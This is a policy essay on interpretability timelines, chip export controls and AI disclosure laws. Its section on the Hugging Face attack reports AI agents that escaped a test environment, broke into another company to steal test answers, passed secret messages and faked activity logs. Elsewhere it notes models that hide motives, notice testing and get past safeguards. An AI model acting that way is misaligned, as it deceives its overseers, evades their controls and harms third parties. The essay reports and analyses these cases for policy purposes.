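Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, wrote that the most ambitious vision of this research, a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking, "is probably dead". Amodei's "MRI" is slightly different, a checkup for faults. It might not require a full account of the mechanism, just as a medical scan can find a tumour without explaining how the body works. So the teams could give up on complete reverse-engineering, which was one route to the "MRI", and still get there another way.

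The teams are currently building something closer to a set of tools for investigating particular suspicions. Developers can use such tools to find out why a model answered in Russian, or whether it noticed a test, but a checkup has to work when nobody suspects anything. The dated goals in Anthropic's roadmap cover security, misuse, policy and monitoring of its internal work, and none concerns interpretability. In October the company also retired its alignment goal in its existing form while it considers a replacement. In practice, then, the teams have postponed the "MRI" without a new date and are working on something more modest for now. The goal for 2027 still looks possible for ordinary faults, but the 12–15% success rate for concealed motives is far short of it.

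The forecast of five to ten years has also become harder to rely on, because the research approach has changed since Amodei made it. The DeepMind team of Nanda, Engels and colleagues "can't rule out" that the more ambitious goals would work with time and investment. It chose nearer ones partly because AGI might be only two to five years away, which would make longer projects too late. A long and credible slowdown could make some of the abandoned projects worth resuming, but the team would still want frequent tests against real tasks even if AGI were twenty years off.

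Some researchers think the pessimists gave up too soon. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that people can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He thinks the field misread its early evidence for superposition, the idea that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an old image model in which almost no neuron in the last layer made sense. With ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. If Cammarata is right, researchers can study networks directly, without first untangling the concepts in each neuron.

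In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tried using single neurons for safety work. In openly available models, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour in models that had received further training. In the LessWrong forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work but regretted that outsiders don't know whether the techniques apply to the leading companies' own models, whose architectures are secret. Legible neurons would help greatly, but they are still far from providing a safety check of a whole model, because a motive may involve thousands of neurons, each with a harmless function.

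### When is a year worth most?

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to deceive anyone, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". DeepMind's team partly supports him, reporting that models now show hints of scheming and awareness of tests, which earlier ones did not, and that researchers have become better at planting faults in models to study. Natural language autoencoders also need capable models, because the verbalizer has to be good at describing things.

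Pause advocates can reply that studying models was only one use for the time. During the six-month pause that the 2023 letter asked for, the laboratories could have agreed on shared safety rules, regardless of how much they learned from studying GPT-4. More than three years later, Amodei is asking Congress for such rules while AI research accelerates.

Weak models were also of some use for interpretability. Cammarata reached his conclusion partly by going back to InceptionV1, and researchers given an extra year in 2023 might have reached it earlier. But the example also supports Amodei, because if Cammarata is right, much of the field spent years drawing wrong conclusions from an outdated model with an unusual architecture, and more time spent on it might have led people further astray.

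An extra year now would probably help interpretability more than an extra year in 2023 would have. Advocates may still have been right to ask for a pause then, since they could not choose which year it would happen and delay has made a halt harder to enforce.

A slowdown would also mean that new models arrived less often, so researchers could spend more of their time finding out what their tools miss. At present, they develop a tool for one generation of models and soon have to adapt it to the next, which may be larger, work for longer and write down less of its reasoning.

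### If AI does the research

AI agents already carry out audits, and Shone and Dunlap had one choose neurons for them. Anthropic considers it plausible in its roadmap that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers in some fields, including AI. Compute could then matter more to interpretability than years of human work.

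Calendar time would still matter if AI automated interpretability research. If AI makes the research *a* times as fast, a delay of *D* months allows *a* × *D* months of work at the old speed. With *a* equal to 5, a two-month waiting period would allow ten months of work. A delay is therefore more valuable after automation than before it, as long as capability researchers can't use the same AIs during the delay. If they can, both kinds of research speed up together and interpretability doesn't catch up.

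A factor of five may also be optimistic for interpretability. AI agents can try thousands of ideas when a computer can mark the results, but nobody has the right answers needed to check a claim about what a model was thinking. Agents could therefore produce explanations much faster than anyone could confirm them. They might also be untrustworthy, and a model with a hidden motive would be a poor auditor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that their method may partly avoid this problem, since training rewards the verbalizer for describing an activation completely, even where the target model would lie about it.

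More staff and compute can only partly substitute for time. According to Wiblin, the field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, yet some of the most experienced still thought complete reverse-engineering was far out of reach. Small experiments need little compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used 16 H100 chips for a day and a half for the main stage of training an autoencoder on Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model. They warn that a frontier model may require a prohibitive amount of compute and time. A company could relieve a compute shortage immediately by moving chips from other work, without slowing down first.

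### Could it speed up capabilities too?

Any understanding of models may also help people build stronger ones, which would use up some of the time gained. The Russian answers are a mild example, since finding the faulty training data helped improve Claude as well as explain its behavior. A reader of Nanda's post imagined a much larger case, in which people understand how a model produces its intelligence well enough to build another from the interpreted parts. That would be the safest kind of AI to inspect, but the same knowledge would greatly help anyone racing to build a more capable one.

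So far the known benefits of interpretability look like repairs, which are weak evidence that it speeds up frontier development. The field's recent changes of direction probably reduce that risk, because checking whether a model has noticed it is being tested reveals less about how to build a better model than a full account of its mechanisms would. Any discovery that does help build better models also matters less under a halt, when nobody may use it to train a larger model, than under pacing, when everyone still can.

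### What would show that a year was enough?

A convincing test would be a harder version of the auditing game. It would use many models, some with hidden motives and some without, so that false alarms counted against the auditors. The auditors would not know which models had hidden motives and would have no access to the training data. The motives would have to arise in different ways, including by accident, and some models would have had practice at evading the tool being tested. All the models would have to be frontier models doing long tasks, because present techniques work poorly there.

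The number of models matters because a few successes prove little. To be 95% confident that a tool misses no more than a share *m* of faulty models, auditors have to catch *n* of them in a row without a miss, where (1 − *m*)ⁿ is at most 0.05:

| Largest acceptable share missed (*m*) | Faulty models to catch in a row (*n*) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The published result for natural language autoencoders concerns one faulty model, and the agent usually failed to find that model's motive. If a year of work raised the success rate to 50% across many models, that would be a good reason to fund another year, but a scan that found nothing wrong would still be weak evidence that a model was safe. If the rate hardly changed despite more staff and compute, that would suggest that a lack of time was not the problem.

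Even if an interpretability tool found every planted fault, the result would cover only models like those in the test, because nobody can plant a fault in a much stronger model that doesn't exist yet. Developers could increase capabilities in small steps and repeat the test at each one, without redesigning the tool to suit the new model. They would then have to move slowly enough to finish each round of tests before the next model arrived.

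## Do chip controls give a lead long enough to use?

American developers can go slowly enough to test each new model only if their lead over China is long enough, and advocates of chip controls hope the controls will make it so. The argument involves three quantities that people often confuse. The compute advantage is a ratio, such as nine times as many chips. The lead is a number of months. The usable lead is the part that would remain even if the follower copied or stole the leader's models. A country could have nine times its rival's compute and a lead of six months, but almost no lead left after one successful theft.

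### How the controls developed

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to require licences for selling China chips that exceeded limits on both computing performance and the speed at which chips exchange data. The rule covered Nvidia's A100 and H100 and many chipmaking machines. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly and needed no licence. A year later the bureau restricted those chips too, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20. The Netherlands and Japan restricted some of their own chipmaking machines in 2023. In December 2024 the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

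The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened the rules. In April 2025 it required licences for the H20, then agreed within months to grant them. That December, President Trump announced that China could buy the far stronger H200, and the January rule set the terms. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Actual sales seem to have been far lower. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s but still earned $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips.

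Export controls can also hold back an American company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order from the same month disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. Withdrawing a finished model doesn't stop its developer from training the next one, so an order like this gains little time for safety research. Still, the government can evidently restrain a leading company at short notice without a new law.

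Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that the November rule on remote access added licence requirements for five countries, mostly in Southeast Asia, where the risk of diversion to China is high. The rule also made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Later that month the Commerce Department restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, and six other Southeast Asian entities. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed was involved in smuggling Nvidia products to China, which the company denies.

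Congress may soon put stricter controls into law. By 9 December, the House's final version of the annual defence bill contained all three export control bills that Amodei wants, and Congress was on track to pass it within days (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). For at least 18 months, the AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

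The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines by foreign companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Their governments would have 150 days to align their rules. Negotiators softened the bill to let companies still service restricted machines in China with American permission.

The OVERWATCH Act would change little about what China can buy today, because the bureau already refuses licences for the strongest chips by default. It would mainly stop the administration from changing its mind, as it did over the H200. The MATCH Act could matter more in the long run because it covers chipmaking machines, which determine how many chips China can produce, but allies strongly oppose it. *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden as supporting the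 Dutch objections. The EU's trade chief, Maros Sefcovic, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

### The compute advantage

Parrack, writing for the research group Forethought, puts the American compute advantage at about nine to one. Other estimates are similar. In May 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* gave the United States 77% of total compute and China 12%, a ratio of a little over six. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, put the ratio at ten. Rhodium Group's figure is about six, but it compares the chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

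*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye work with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. They counted the cooling units on each building and calculated how much heat the units could remove, which indicates how much power the computers inside can use. They found four buildings with dense cooling, three of which appeared to be running. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month lag between sale and use, to work out which chips the buildings probably held.

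Horinger's operating buildings hold an estimated 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 76% of the performance of an Nvidia H100, so the buildings have about as much compute as 81,000 H100s, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger has about 7% as much compute as the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Accounting only for the uncertainty about Horinger, the share could be anywhere from 3% to 12%.

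This comparison covers only one site in each country, and two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger. But even all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, an estimated 907,000, would together equal about 690,000 H100s, well below Colossus 2 alone.

Smuggled chips could therefore make a large difference. Scher and colleagues' smuggling estimate ranges from 100,000 to a million H100s. The low end is about a seventh of the compute in all those 910Cs, and the high end exceeds that compute by almost half. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

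### How many months is it worth?

The American lead in capability is much smaller. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that DeepSeek had come close to American models 7 to 10 months older. In November 2026 he estimated that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and Parrack describes a "few month lead" in research. These are informed judgements rather than precise measurements. Comparisons of released models alone may also miss stronger ones that companies use internally.

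RAND offers one reason why such a large compute advantage gives such a short lead. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country with much less compute can still complete a few competitive training runs. It falls further behind in how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve.

Better methods also help the follower catch up. Suppose that both sides know the same methods, and that the leader trains its models with *R* times as much compute. Each year, better methods and new chips together let the follower get *g* times as much out of its training. The follower then reaches the leader's present level after

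log *R* ÷ log *g* years.

According to Parrack, a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart. The table shows the lead this would give the company if it also used 3.5 times as much compute for training, and how much that lead would grow if its advantage doubled.

| Follower's yearly gain (*g*) | Lead from a 3.5-fold advantage | Extra lead if the advantage doubles |
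|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 months | 8 months |
| 6 | 8 months | 5 months |
| 12 | 6 months | 3 months |

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed by two-thirds a year, which corresponds to a gain of 3. If the follower's compute also doubles every year, the gain is 6, and the lead is close to Amodei's figure. The formula is crude, but it explains how a country can have several times its rival's compute and still be less than a year ahead.

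Rhodium Group estimates that the American advantage would double in 2027, from 6 times to 12, if the government stopped smuggling and unregulated remote access and withdrew the H200 licences. On these assumptions, doubling the advantage would eventually add three to eight months to the lead. That could extend the present lead of 6 to 12 months to roughly the one or two years Amodei hoped for in 2025.

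Without that improvement, a leader that used half its lead would gain three to six months for safety work. This is more than a 60–90 day waiting period would probably add before AI research is fully automated, but much less than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The current lead already includes whatever the controls have contributed since 2022, so adding that contribution would count it twice.

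### When better methods replace chips

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4 by Anthropic's chief science officer, further weakens the case for a close link between chips and capability (Kaplan, 2026). It attributes most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years to better algorithms. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

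This is not much compute for a large data centre. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, Horinger could perform 10²⁶ operations in:

10²⁶ ÷ (81,000 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.2 million seconds, or two weeks.

Huawei's chips would probably run less efficiently than this, but even at a quarter of the speed the job would take only two months. If Chinese developers knew Anthropic's methods, a chip shortage would not stop them from training many of its models. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, concludes that unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to build dangerous AI, or already are. A reply pointed out that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its strongest ones may well have used more computing power.

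Companies have to find new methods before they can use them in a final training run, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Chip controls may therefore hinder a Chinese company's research more than its final training run.

The evidence on how much compute such research needs is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimated the compute used to develop 36 pretraining improvements found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them would still have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, so a chip shortage would have to be extreme to stop this kind of progress. But among the improvements that used significant compute, the amount needed doubled every year, so shortages may slow progress more over time. The study also counts improvements without showing how much each one mattered.

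*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes the opposite, that compute limits algorithmic progress. In its model, the length of tasks AI can complete grows at a pace tied to compute growth, so slower compute growth also slows capability growth. As the paper notes, the model would no longer be accurate if AI systems began to improve their own software rapidly without more chips, which is close to the situation Amodei fears.

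Better methods do not automatically help the follower catch up, either. As Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out, a method that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap in compute unchanged. To close the gap, a company with few chips needs to find better methods first, or find ones that help it more than they help rivals with more chips. Even so, faster progress shortens the lead that the same gap gives, as the table above shows.

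### Could a leader spend compute on safety and stay ahead?

Parrack argues that the United States has room to limit the pace of frontier AI development because its real advantage is in chips. A company with 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once. Research does not speed up in proportion to compute, so Parrack estimates the company would do research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. It could give up some of that speed to make its models safer.

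These figures fit a rule in which research speed rises with the square root of compute, since √3.5 is about 1.87. More generally, if the leader uses a share *f* of its compute for capability research, its speed relative to the follower is

(3.5 × *f*)^β,

where β measures how much research benefits from compute. If β is 1, doubling the compute doubles the speed, and if β is 0, extra compute makes no difference. Using β = 0.5, a leader that moved half of its research compute to safety would still advance about 1.3 times as fast as its rival. It could move as much as 71% and keep pace.

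| β | Leader's speed with all its compute | With half | Share needed to keep pace | Share needed if copying makes the follower 1.5 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 29% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 29% | 64% |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 29% | More than it has |

If the two companies differ only in compute, the leader needs to spend 29% of its compute on capability research to keep pace, whatever the value of β, because both companies then put the same amount of compute into it. A lower β only makes a lead grow more slowly. But if the follower has another advantage, such as copying, then at β = 0.3 the leader could put every chip into capability research and still lose ground.

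Nobody knows the value of β. It could be low because some experiments have to wait for the results of others, however many chips are available. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts of explosive progress should consider how quickly people get better at doing more research in parallel, as well as how much research effort they have. A company with ten times as many AI researchers would still have to run some experiments one after another.

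The lead's history is another reason for caution. If American companies did research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, they would gain almost a month of lead every month. Over the 22 months between Amodei's two estimates, the lead would have grown by about 19 months, but it hardly changed. Something, perhaps distillation or published research, has made up for the Chinese companies' lack of chips. Parrack reasonably replies that chips matter more as AI does more of the research, because AIs doing research need chips to run. The past may therefore understate the future advantage from having more chips, but the record so far doesn't support the predicted 1.9.

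If methods continue to spread quickly, the earlier table is a better guide. A leader that moved half of its capability compute to safety would halve its advantage, which would shorten its lead by three to eight months. The lead would then hold steady. This might be worthwhile for a company that is a year ahead, but one that is only five months ahead could lose its whole lead.

Parrack also considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States could not. If the leading Chinese company had a quarter of the country's chips, getting the rest would quadruple its compute. It would then have slightly more than the American company, which has 3.5 times the Chinese company's present compute. American companies could pool theirs too, but they would probably need the government's help to do it legally.

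OpenAI has lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. Parrack's most practical argument is that a steadier pace might add little or no delay overall if it prevented such setbacks. This is plausible for a company whose agents have repeatedly broken into other people's computers, but it can't justify slowing down by more time than the avoided setbacks would have taken.

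### Do controls push China to make its own chips?

Huang has long argued for looser controls. Critics like him think restrictions speed up China's move to its own chips, and that selling to China would keep it dependent on American technology. China's progress partly supports their view. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model.

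Training a model is harder than serving one to customers, but Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to power training runs too. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim.

China's main problem is still making enough chips. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not make enough for customers at home. That month Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiplied the number of chips each company makes by the performance of each chip, and estimated that Huawei would produce about a twenty-fifth as much total compute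 as Nvidia.

High-bandwidth memory is a large part of the difficulty for Chinese chipmakers. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories produce more. But by then Nvidia would also get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, so its total output would be about 99 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China made for it, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's. These figures assume that Huawei stays with older manufacturing processes, which the controls on chipmaking machines are meant to ensure.

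China would probably have tried to build its own chips without the controls, since it wants to be self-reliant. The question is how much faster the controls make it go. Rhodium Group's scenarios help to test this, because they vary American policy and Chinese chipmaking separately:

| American policy | Advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
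|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: Chinese firms rent compute through American cloud companies | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter: strong enforcement and no H200 sales | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

In the case most favourable to Huang's argument, strict controls make Chinese chipmaking grow quickly and looser ones keep it slow. Even then, strict controls would leave the United States better off until 2030. Its advantage in 2027 would be much larger than under looser controls, and in 2030 it would be fivefold under either policy. After 2030 Huang's argument becomes stronger, because China would have more factories under strict controls and could keep expanding them.

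Chip controls may give the largest lead before 2030, the earliest date in Amodei's forecast for the "MRI for AI", and a smaller one when the interpretability tools are ready. That timing is awkward for anyone who wants to use the lead for this work. The controls suit people who expect powerful AI before 2030 and would use the lead immediately.

Rhodium Group expects the United States to follow a muddled path between the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influences on the White House will keep it from committing to either. Anthropic is more pessimistic about half-measures. In one of its two scenarios for 2028, American policymakers leave the loopholes open, and Chinese companies quickly catch up with the frontier.

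### What the follower can copy

All the estimates so far assume that the leader keeps its lead until it chooses to use it. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models, steal their weights or copy the secrets behind them. Stolen training methods would help China build its own models, as far as its chips allow.

But the follower also has less to copy when the leader slows down. This is partly why Lifland and colleagues think the United States could regulate at home first and seek an international agreement later.

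Suppose the two sides are advancing at the same speed, and the leader then works at half speed for a year, making six months less progress than it would have. If the follower does all its own research, it gains six months on the leader. If a third of the follower's progress comes from copying the leader, and copying slows in proportion to the leader's progress, the follower loses two months and gains only four. If the share is two-thirds, the follower gains only two months.

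The benefit would come later than this calculation suggests. A follower that is nine months behind can keep learning from models the leader has already released, so it may not slow down at all at first. The slowdown grows as the follower gets closer and runs out of better models to copy. A follower that only copied could never overtake the leader, although Epoch AI notes that catching up makes it easier to move ahead later.

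*America First*, a blog post written after the employees' letter, asks whether the United States could therefore slow AI development alone. It argues that only one country can produce a frontier model, and that a global agreement is needed only if China would otherwise overtake the United States. The American lead has been stable since early 2025 despite a large difference in compute, which is consistent with heavy copying by Chinese companies. But good researchers and efficient methods at those companies could have produced the same result. In that case, the companies would keep advancing when the Americans slowed down. Policymakers might learn which explanation is right only by slowing down.

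Theft of weights has no such offsetting benefit, and the risk of it depends on how the leader uses its time. A company that delays training, as Anthropic has, creates no new weights to steal during the delay, while one that finishes a powerful model and then studies it for six months has to protect it throughout. Interpretability researchers need the finished model, so the kind of delay most useful to them also carries the greatest risk of theft.

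Parrack writes that frontier companies are not on track to protect themselves against a determined state and would probably need government help. Pacing would give them more time to improve their security, which is partly why Anthropic postponed its next training run. Stronger security would protect the lead more directly than stricter chip controls, because a shortage of chips does not make stolen weights less capable.

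The United States would keep its compute advantage after the theft, though. Parrack assumes that it has nine units of compute to China's one, that China puts half of its compute into research and development, and that the United States matches that amount. The United States would then have 8.5 units left for running AI systems and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. If four American companies each matched China's research separately, the ratio would still be 14 to 1. China could have an equally good model but run far fewer copies of it, for business or defence. This makes losing the lead less dangerous for the United States, but it doesn't give researchers more time to make the first powerful models safe.

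## Do disclosure rules and company promises make developers hold back?

A lead in AI gives interpretability research more time only if the companies in the lead slow down. In 2025, Amodei doubted that they would, yet the only law he wanted for US companies was one requiring them to disclose their safety practices.

### How disclosure could slow a company

Suppose one company tests each new model for three months before release, a rival tests for two weeks, and both must disclose this. Customers who fear a faulty model may move to the careful company, and safety researchers may prefer to work there. Legislators can see that three months of testing is feasible and require it. If this pressure leads the rival to test for three months too, its models come out later. This is the "race to the top" that Amodei hoped for.

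A careful company can push a rival to be more careful only if outsiders can compare the companies accurately, and if enough customers and staff care more about safety than about having the strongest model. The rival also has to copy the careful company's testing, but it could instead copy the safety document, which takes a few days.

Anthropic published one of the first safety documents in 2023. When California passed its disclosure law, SB 53, two years later, the legislature found that the major developers had voluntarily made such documents standard practice, although not all of them reported enough. AGORA's archive of AI laws includes the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

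Disclosure can also inform later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a dilemma for lawmakers, who may entrench useless rules if they act early and may leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to give them the evidence to write better laws. On this view, a disclosure law can succeed without slowing any developer, provided that lawmakers act on the evidence before powerful AI arrives. One of the report's authors has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

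### What California and New York require

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the final version.

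| Duty | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | Usually every three months, in confidence | Every three months, in confidence |
| Report serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

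SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, and forbids companies to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks.

Amodei wanted companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test their models. California's SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover, including how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside evaluators. Interpretability is not one of them, and the word appears nowhere in the law. New York based its framework requirements on California's wording. A company that relied entirely on behavioural tests could therefore comply with both laws. Anthropic voluntarily publishes interpretability evidence with its models. New York's new AI office can require further reporting by rule, so it could perhaps ask for such evidence without a new law.

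Companies also have a lot of freedom over what they write. SB 53 sets no particular standards for the disclosures, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) before the final vote. A company must follow its framework, but it may change the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may also black out passages to protect trade secrets or security, as long as it describes the kind of material it removed and why. Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to be subject to it.

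The compute threshold may leave a bigger gap, because Kaplan puts most of Anthropic's 2026 models below 10²⁶ operations. If he counts operations as the law does, those models are not legally "frontier models", and Anthropic could have released them without the reports that frontier models require. Starting in January, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definition.

### The attack on Hugging Face

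In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents joined the attack, an attempt to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. At a hearing in August, a state official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

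On a plausible reading, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the faked logs. Most kinds of reportable incident involve death, injury or the harm from a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and the faked logs come close to it. But such deception is reportable only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside tests designed to provoke it.

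The public learned the details because OpenAI published them and let outside researchers investigate. OpenAI limited the investigation to 18 days in June and July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May, and the researchers agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That bill would have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

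A reporting rule also cannot make a company disclose what it has not noticed. The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

It is otherwise hard to say how well companies obey SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the responsible Assembly committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. The state has since acted against OpenAI. In August, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the attack, and in September he served a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He told a conference that month that his office was also looking "very closely" at Anthropic. According to *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026), the scrutiny followed the companies' own safety warnings.

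On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. The title page of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. Bonta says OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive, and he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found in its models.

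If California wins, a broken safety promise could cost a company far more than the million-dollar fine. Published promises would then restrain developers better than SB 53 does by itself, but companies would also have a reason to promise less. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, accuses Anthropic of already doing this. He says it was the first company to write a second, weaker framework for legal compliance alongside its main safety policy, and that the weaker one contains no binding rules on internal use. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defends the second framework as necessary for flexibility.

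OpenAI did change its political position in August, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This looks a little like the race to the top, except that an attack on another company seems to have prompted the request, rather than a comparison with a more careful rival.

### Why Amodei asked for more than disclosure

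By June 2026, Amodei no longer thought disclosure was enough, and he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation". He still thought disclosure had been right for 2025, when nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, and laws written in advance could easily have missed the worst ones. He changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that Anthropic judged it unsafe for general release.

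He proposed that qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. If the results were unacceptable, the government could block the model's release or reverse it.

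A rule that requires models to pass a safety test before release could gain time, because a company whose model fails has to fix the problem first. Under a disclosure rule, the company may publish a worrying test result and still release the model the same day. A mandatory test also applies to the company's rivals, so it loses less by being careful. Companies would have a commercial reason to do the safety work early, because they could not earn anything from a model that failed.

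But the June proposal covered only the release of models, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI. A company whose model failed testing could also keep using it to build the next one. The law Amodei outlined in November would close much of this gap by letting the government block training and internal use and by adding waiting periods. In the test for loss of control, evaluators would also have to recognise when a model is behaving well because it suspects it is being tested, which current interpretability tools can't do reliably.

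In June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5, reportedly because Amazon researchers had got around the model's safeguards. According to *AISN #75*, the newsletter of the nonprofit research group Center for AI Safety, Anthropic objected that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant, and that Fable's safeguards were better than any earlier model's. Amodei's proposal includes protections against arbitrary decisions, so he could consistently support a power to block models and oppose this use of it. But regulators can expect the same defence from every company whose model fails.

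### The promise Anthropic dropped

For more than two years Anthropic had a rule stricter than either state's law. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. Anthropic made this promise without waiting for competitors to do the same.

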